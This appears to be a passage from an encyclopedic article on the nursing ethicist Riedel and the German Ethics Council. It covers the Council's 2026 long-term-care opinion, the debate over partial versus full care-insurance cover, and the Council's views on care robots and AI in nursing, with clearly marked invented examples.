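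The Council's wider ideal is a "caring society", which Schlögl-Flierl described as networks based in municipalities, in which professional carers and local authorities work with relatives, neighbours and volunteers. A government short of money could use this ideal to justify leaving the work to neighbours and volunteers, and most of those who took it on would probably be women again. The Council's call to prevent one-sided or excessive burdens addresses this risk, but a municipality would need paid staff to organise such a network and to notice when a volunteer is exhausted.

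### What Riedel argued herself

Riedel's own statements focus on political responsibility and the nursing profession. In a January 2026 press release issued before the hearing, she argued that care reform was urgent and concerned everyone, because anyone may one day need care or have to give it (Deutscher Ethikrat, 2026). She saw the central question as how a humane society wants to organise long-term care. In December she told journalists that people who see care only as a cost problem for the insurance system misjudge its importance, Deutschlandfunk reported.

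Riedel thinks politicians are responsible for creating the conditions for good care in "smaller units" such as a family, a neighbourhood or a home, and she does not expect families and care services to manage by themselves. She goes further than the international code of ethics for nurses because she addresses the people who can change bad working conditions.

Her most specific demand is that the federal government give master's-level nursing roles a legal basis, and she names two. An advanced practice nurse has extended clinical skills and might take charge of complicated dementia care across several wards. A community health nurse works in a district on prevention, advice and coordination, and might notice that a man caring for his wife has stopped sleeping and arrange help before he collapses. Riedel expects these roles to improve the quality of care, relieve families and make nursing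 more attractive while nurses are scarce.

Legal recognition may well not be enough. Riedel has pointed out that German care homes employ hardly any nurses with degrees and are not required to. A protected title would not change this unless somebody also paid for the posts. Nurses who go back to university may also work fewer shifts in the short run. The proposal would benefit universities that teach nursing, including Riedel's own, though this does not make it wrong.

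Riedel also argued that nurses are more satisfied and more likely to stay if they can work in line with their professional ethos. This argument fits her work on moral distress and gives employers a practical reason to take ethics seriously, since experienced nurses are difficult to replace. But pay, shift patterns and physical strain also affect whether nurses leave, and an ethics culture would do little to change those.

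### Who should pay

German long-term care insurance pays fixed amounts that depend on how much care a person needs, and the person pays the rest. In care homes, residents' share averaged about 3,000 euros a month in 2025 for those in their first year. People who cannot afford their share can apply for *Hilfe zur Pflege*, a means-tested form of social assistance.

The Council wants to keep partial cover and proposes a mix of social insurance, a "reasonable" contribution from people's own means, additional funded savings, and tax-financed assistance for those whose means are not enough. It rejects full-cost insurance. The economist Nils Goldschmidt, a Council member, explained that full cover would be expensive and would protect a good deal of inheritable wealth without much improving the position of people with low incomes and few assets.

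In an invented example, a nursing home charges two residents 3,000 euros a month each after the insurance has paid its part, half for care and half for room, food and the building. A widow with a pension of 1,200 euros and no savings hands over nearly all of it, and social assistance pays the difference. A retired dentist with a pension of 2,000 euros pays the missing 1,000 from her assets. If the insurance took over all care costs, both bills would fall to 1,500 euros. The widow would still hand over nearly all her pension, and most of the saving on her bill would go to the social assistance office. The dentist could keep her assets for her children. Insurance that also paid for room and food would help the widow more, but German proposals for full cover usually leave those costs with the resident.

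The economist Heinz Rothgang argues the opposing case. In *Alternative Ausgestaltung der Pflegeversicherung III*, Rothgang, Kalwitzki and Preuß (2025) proposed full insurance with a limit on what people pay themselves. They wrote it for a campaign called Initiative Pro-Pflegereform, 21 months before the Council's opinion, so it is not a reply to Goldschmidt. At present the insurance pays a fixed amount and the resident bears every price rise. Their first step is to swap these shares, so that the resident pays a fixed amount and the insurance bears the rises.

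Rothgang and colleagues judge care insurance partly by whether it protects people's standard of living. By this test, the resident who matters most is a third one, with a pension of 1,700 euros and modest savings. Today she uses up her savings and then needs social assistance after a lifetime of work. If her contribution were capped at 1,500 euros, she could pay it from her pension and have 200 euros left. Goldschmidt's comparison between people with wealth to pass on and people with very little leaves her out. Rothgang and colleagues also call for distributing the burden more fairly and broadening the financial base. This would change who pays but would not make care cheaper, and the dentist's children would still benefit.

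The two sides disagree about what care insurance is for. If its purpose is to prevent poverty, the Council's mix is more economical, as long as assistance is generous and people are not ashamed to claim it. If it should also protect ordinary savings against the bad luck of a long illness, as health insurance does, partial cover fails many people of moderate means. Much depends on what counts as a "reasonable" contribution. Funded savings also come too late for people who are already old.

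Politically, the Council is not alone in its position. Deutsches Ärzteblatt's *Pflichtenheft für Pflegekommission* (2026) reported in October that a care commission was to look for "adequate" partial cover. The SPD, however, has campaigned for a limit on what care home residents pay for their care. Riedel, whom the SPD nominated, was thus spokesperson for an opinion that departs from the party's policy, which is some evidence that nominees do not simply follow party lines. Deutsches Ärzteblatt's *Ethikrat* (2026) pictured her at the presentation beside Goldschmidt, Schlögl-Flierl and Frister. Goldschmidt made the case against full cover there, while Riedel was reported as saying more generally that the state bears the main responsibility for distributing the financial burden fairly.

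### Other ethics bodies and declared interests

Riedel has belonged to the ethics commission of the German Society for Nursing Science since 2016 and has been its vice-chair since 2024. As a research ethics committee, it reviews study plans before the research starts, checking the risks to participants, the protection of their data and whether they can freely agree or refuse. Free consent needs particular care in nursing research, because a resident may find it hard to turn down a study when the nurse who washes her every morning asks her to take part.

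Hospital ethics committees, such as the one at the Ludwigsburg Clinic north of Stuttgart, advise on the treatment of individual patients, for example when relatives and doctors disagree about whether to keep ventilating someone who can no longer express a wish. They also write guidelines and train staff. The decision about treatment remains with the doctor and the patient, or the patient's legal representative.

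Riedel also belongs to two professional societies, the Academy for Ethics in Medicine and the German Society for Palliative Medicine. The academy brings together people from medicine, nursing, philosophy, law and other fields, and publishes recommendations on topics such as ethics guidelines and ethical competence. The society promotes research, training and standards in the care of people with incurable illness. Its members include nurses as well as doctors, which suits Riedel's work on sedation in hospices.

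Since 2008 Riedel has sat on the foundation board of the Diakonissenanstalt Stuttgart, a Protestant institution that began as a community of nursing deaconesses and still works in health care and elderly care. She lists no other post on a governing or supervisory body in her declaration of interests for the Council. She also declares that she regularly advises health-care institutions and associations on ethics, and that she has no leading or advisory role in any interest group. These ties are relevant to the 2026 opinion because care providers have a stake in how the state pays for care. They do not seem to have swayed the opinion in the providers' financial favour, since the Council rejected the full insurance that would have brought the most public money into care homes.

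## Robots and artificial intelligence in nursing care

Riedel does not appear to have made any statement of her own about care robots or artificial intelligence (AI) in nursing. The closest is a line in the January 2025 slides in which she and three colleagues proposed the Council's opinion on long-term care. They listed a trend towards technology and digitalisation as one of four changes in the field, alongside the debate on assisted suicide and the stronger focus on prevention, but did not say there whether they welcomed the trend. Their reading list included the health ministry's digital strategy and a 2019 study of assistive technology from the national association of health insurers.

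A year later Riedel introduced the subject at the Council's public hearing on long-term care. In the Council's transcript, she describes care as building a relationship, often through bodily contact, and discusses the care that nurses have to leave undone and the strain on relatives. She did not mention technology. Her description does not imply a suspicion of machines, since many people who think of care this way would also want a lifting aid. The Council has taken detailed positions on robots and AI, but these do not show what Riedel herself thinks.

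### Care first, then the robot

The German Ethics Council published *Robotics for Good Care* in March 2020, seven weeks before Riedel joined. The Council had prepared for this publication at its annual meeting in Berlin the previous summer. According to the programme, Deutscher Ethikrat's *Pflege* (2019), the ethicist Aimee van Wynsberghe spoke on whether the robot or the care comes first.

The German Ethics Council avoids the term "nursing robot" because it might suggest that a machine could work as a nurse's equal or replace her. A robot can find new ways to reach a goal that someone has set for it, but the Council holds that it cannot responsibly choose the goal, so a person must always answer for what it does. The Council also cites a differing view from Oliver Bendel, who writes on machine ethics and thinks care robots should have at least some moral capabilities.

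The Council defines good care as involving two tasks. The first is to preserve or restore the abilities a person needs for everyday life and for making their own decisions. If a carer buttons a man's shirt every morning because it is quicker, he may lose the ability to do it himself. A device that helps him manage the buttons could be better care than a hurried carer who does them for him.

The second task is the relationship with the person receiving care. A nurse learns from research how to move someone from a bed to a wheelchair, but she has to watch that person's face and posture to know whether it is going well today. A lifting robot takes away some of the touch that calms people, but it may protect their modesty, and it leaves the nurse free to talk to them during the lift.

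In a 2018 survey by the Centre for Quality in Care, which the Council cites, three quarters of respondents approved of a robot that reminds people to take medication, eat or drink. Approval fell to 65 per cent for help in getting up after a fall and to about half for help with going to the toilet. The survey asked about an imaginary robot that worked perfectly, so the numbers measure openness to an idea. In a speech published by Deutscher Ethikrat (2019), Peter Dabrock, then the Council's chair, cited a survey in which 52.9 per cent feared that care robots would deepen inequality until only the wealthy could afford care by people.

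### Three kinds of robot

The Council sorts care robots by function, following the researchers Amanda and Noel Sharkey. Newer machines often combine several functions, but each function has its own benefits and dangers.

| Kind | Examples | Possible benefit | Danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistive | Feeding and lifting aids, exoskeletons, carts that fetch laundry or medication | More independence for the person, less physical strain for the carer | Helpers come by less often, or managers give them extra work elsewhere |
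| Monitoring | Mobile devices that check body functions or give reminders | A longer life in one's own home | Less privacy for both sides, and relatives who think they need to visit less |
| Companion | Robot seals, cats and dogs | Better mood, less loneliness | Deception, and distress when the robot breaks |

Companion robots are the most disputed. Critics think the robots infantilise old people and give a false impression of affection. The Council points to studies in which the robot seal Paro and the robot dog Aibo improved mood and reduced stress, particularly in people with dementia. It also cites a study in which people with advanced dementia watched a robot dog and talked to it but hesitated to touch it. The Council takes this as a sign that they dealt with the machine on their own terms. That is a generous reading, since people also hesitate to touch an unfamiliar dog they believe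 is real.

In 2020 the Council thought it unlikely that care homes would use more sophisticated talking robots in the foreseeable future. It expected high costs and considered it extremely difficult to recognize the speech of people who articulate poorly. ChatGPT was released more than two years later, and conversation is now much less of an obstacle, though a fluent chatbot does not reduce the cost of the robot's body.

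### Who has to answer for what

The Council assigns responsibility at three levels. At the first, the person in need of care and the carer discuss whether to use a robot, and the person in need of care makes the final decision. Staff have to explain the expected benefit, the alternatives and what will happen if the person refuses. If someone with dementia cannot consent, relatives, nurses and doctors try to work out what he or she would have wanted.

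Those deciding whether to use a robot in nursing care should consider the person's well-being, self-determination, identity, relationships, privacy and sense of modesty. These can conflict. A robot arm may let a woman eat without help and feel more capable. But if she spills food on her blouse, visitors may think less of her, and she may lose the company of the assistant who used to sit with her at lunch.

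The German Ethics Council says developers should start from what people need and involve them, together with nurses, while the robot is still in development. It adds that men dominate the information technology sector, while most people who give and receive care are women. Care homes, in the Council's view, have to train their staff, listen to nurses' experience before introducing a robot, and keep checking whether it still suits each resident. Saving money or posts is not a sufficient reason to use one. Robots also have a technical limit, because engineers design machines for events that repeat exactly, and no two lunches with the same resident go quite the same way. The Council concedes that AI might partly change this, but carers and institutions would remain responsible.

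At the level of society, the main issues are access, money, safety and data. If research showed that a robot belonged to the basic standard of care, the Council would want social insurance law to guarantee it, and care homes might have to offer it. In the Council's view, the money must not come out of nurses' pay or staffing. The Council also wants reliable compensation for people injured by robots, and suggests strict liability, under which the victim does not have to prove fault.

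The Council insists that technology cannot replace human interaction in care, but it also asks for care guidelines that specify which activities technology may take over completely or in part. These demands are hard to carry out together. They are compatible if we can separate a task from the relationship around it, but the Sharkeys doubt that we can, at least for lifting and washing, because they think trust grows during these chores. The Council reports their objection but leaves guideline writers to decide which activities technology may take over.

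### An illustration: the seal and the night monitor

The following case is invented. Mrs Brandt is 86, has early dementia and lives in a care home. Her daughter visits on Sundays. Mrs Brandt often rings at night because she is lonely, and she has fallen twice on the way to the bathroom. The home offers her a robot seal for company and a small mobile device that checks on her at night and alerts the nurse.

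Under the Council's conditions, staff first show Mrs Brandt both machines and explain what the monitoring device records and who can see it. Suppose she laughs at the seal and wants to keep it, but refuses to be monitored in the bathroom. She keeps the seal, and the home has to find another way to prevent falls, perhaps a night light and a walk to the bathroom before bed. Staff must respect her refusal even though the device would make her safer and the nurse's night easier.

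The seal has to bring Mrs Brandt closer to people, as the Council hopes, for example by prompting her to tell an assistant sitting with her about a dog she had as a child. It fails this test if staff put it on her lap at two o'clock so that nobody has to look in until supper. The night monitor would have carried a similar risk, since a daughter who gets a message every morning that all is well may come less often. The Council warned of both dangers at its press conference on the opinion. In its published statement, it wrote that it would be "questionable" if people met their emotional needs mainly through companion robots, or if relatives came to regard visits as unnecessary because of monitoring (Deutscher Ethikrat, 2020).

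A year later, the problem is harder because Mrs Brandt's dementia has worsened and she now believes that the seal is alive. The Council opposes using robots to deceive people, but nobody told her that the seal was alive, and the Council has no general rule on how far carers should encourage such attachments. It asks them to observe closely and with empathy. Then the seal breaks. The Council recognises that losing a robot can lead to disappointment or even a depressive episode. Quietly replacing the seal with an identical one would spare Mrs Brandt the grief but deceive her.

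### Is the Council too cautious?

The Council wants sufficient evidence that a robot improves care before homes use it as standard, and it compares robots with an attentive nurse who has time to talk. Someone who works nights in an understaffed home may find this position detached from their working conditions, because at three in the morning the alternative to a robot is often nobody. Good studies take years, and a principle about human interaction does little for a thirsty resident in the meantime.

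The Council demands evidence only for standard use, so homes can still try robots out, and it wants people to have fair access to those that clearly help. Staffing levels are also a choice, and if a robot makes a night with one nurse just about bearable, the home has less reason to pay for a second. At the 2020 press conference the Council warned that assistive robots could increase nurses' workload and that their high cost could lead to cuts in staff budgets. The demand for evidence was also not holding back many useful products. The government had funded research on care technology for years, but by 2020 only a few of the results were ready for the market.

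The objection is convincing for machines that do one simple job, like helping someone up from the floor or reminding them to drink. These should be compared with the care that residents actually get. The Council's caution seems right for companion robots, because staff in a busy home can easily treat a resident's loneliness as dealt with once she has a robot.

### The 2023 opinion on humans and machines

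In March 2023 the Council published *Mensch und Maschine* ("humans and machines"), its opinion on AI. Its test for delegating a task to a machine is whether this expands or diminishes people's ability to act responsibly and shape their own lives. The answer can differ among people affected by the same system. The Council's main cases were medicine, schools, public communication and public administration, but the test is easy to apply to nursing too. Software that drafts the care record may give a nurse more time for her residents. If it also decides whom she visits first, she loses some of her professional judgement, and staff may be unable to explain to a resident why he has to wait.

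Riedel was a member of the Council by then. Judith Simon, a philosopher of technology, led the working group, with Julian Nida-Rümelin as her deputy. It is unclear whether Riedel belonged to the group. In her talk to the Swiss network in April 2026, Riedel mentioned humans and machines as one of the Council's recent topics, but Augsburger's minutes record no opinion from her on it.

### German care in 2025 and 2026

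German care homes that want to use AI still have to solve ordinary problems. *KI in der Pflege zwischen Anspruch und Realität* (Sarwary, Wielga and Enste, 2026) recommends stable computer networks, systems that can exchange data, regular practical training and open communication with staff in residential elderly care. If systems cannot exchange data, a new AI tool may just give nurses another screen to fill in. Robots are also still being discussed and tested. *Robotik in der Pflege?* (Fabisch, 2026) documents a July workshop in Zittau where 18 people from nursing, management, research and technology discussed opportunities, inhibitions and limits. The workshop was too small to show how many homes use robots. The government's draft reform of care insurance includes support for digitalisation and innovation (Deutscher Verein, *Stellungnahme zum Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Neuordnung der Pflegeversicherung*,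 2026).

The German Nursing Council, an umbrella body for nursing organisations, has set a condition similar to the Ethics Council's. It wants technology to strengthen, not replace, the time nurses have for relationships, while protecting data and quality (Deutscher Pflegerat (2025)). This is hard to achieve in practice, because software that saves a nurse half an hour of paperwork gives her no more time for each resident if her manager then assigns her two more.

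When the German Ethics Council presented its opinion on long-term care in December 2026, its announcement emphasized care by relatives, professional nursing and financing rather than technology, though the opinion itself may well mention technology. AI did come up at the hearing in January. Christine Vogler, president of the German Nursing Council, complained that nurses have no voice of their own on the Federal Joint Committee, where doctors, hospitals and insurers set many of the rules of German health care. She expects AI to perpetuate the system's false incentives and gaps in care on a scale nobody can yet foresee, and bedside nurses to bear responsibility for the consequences.
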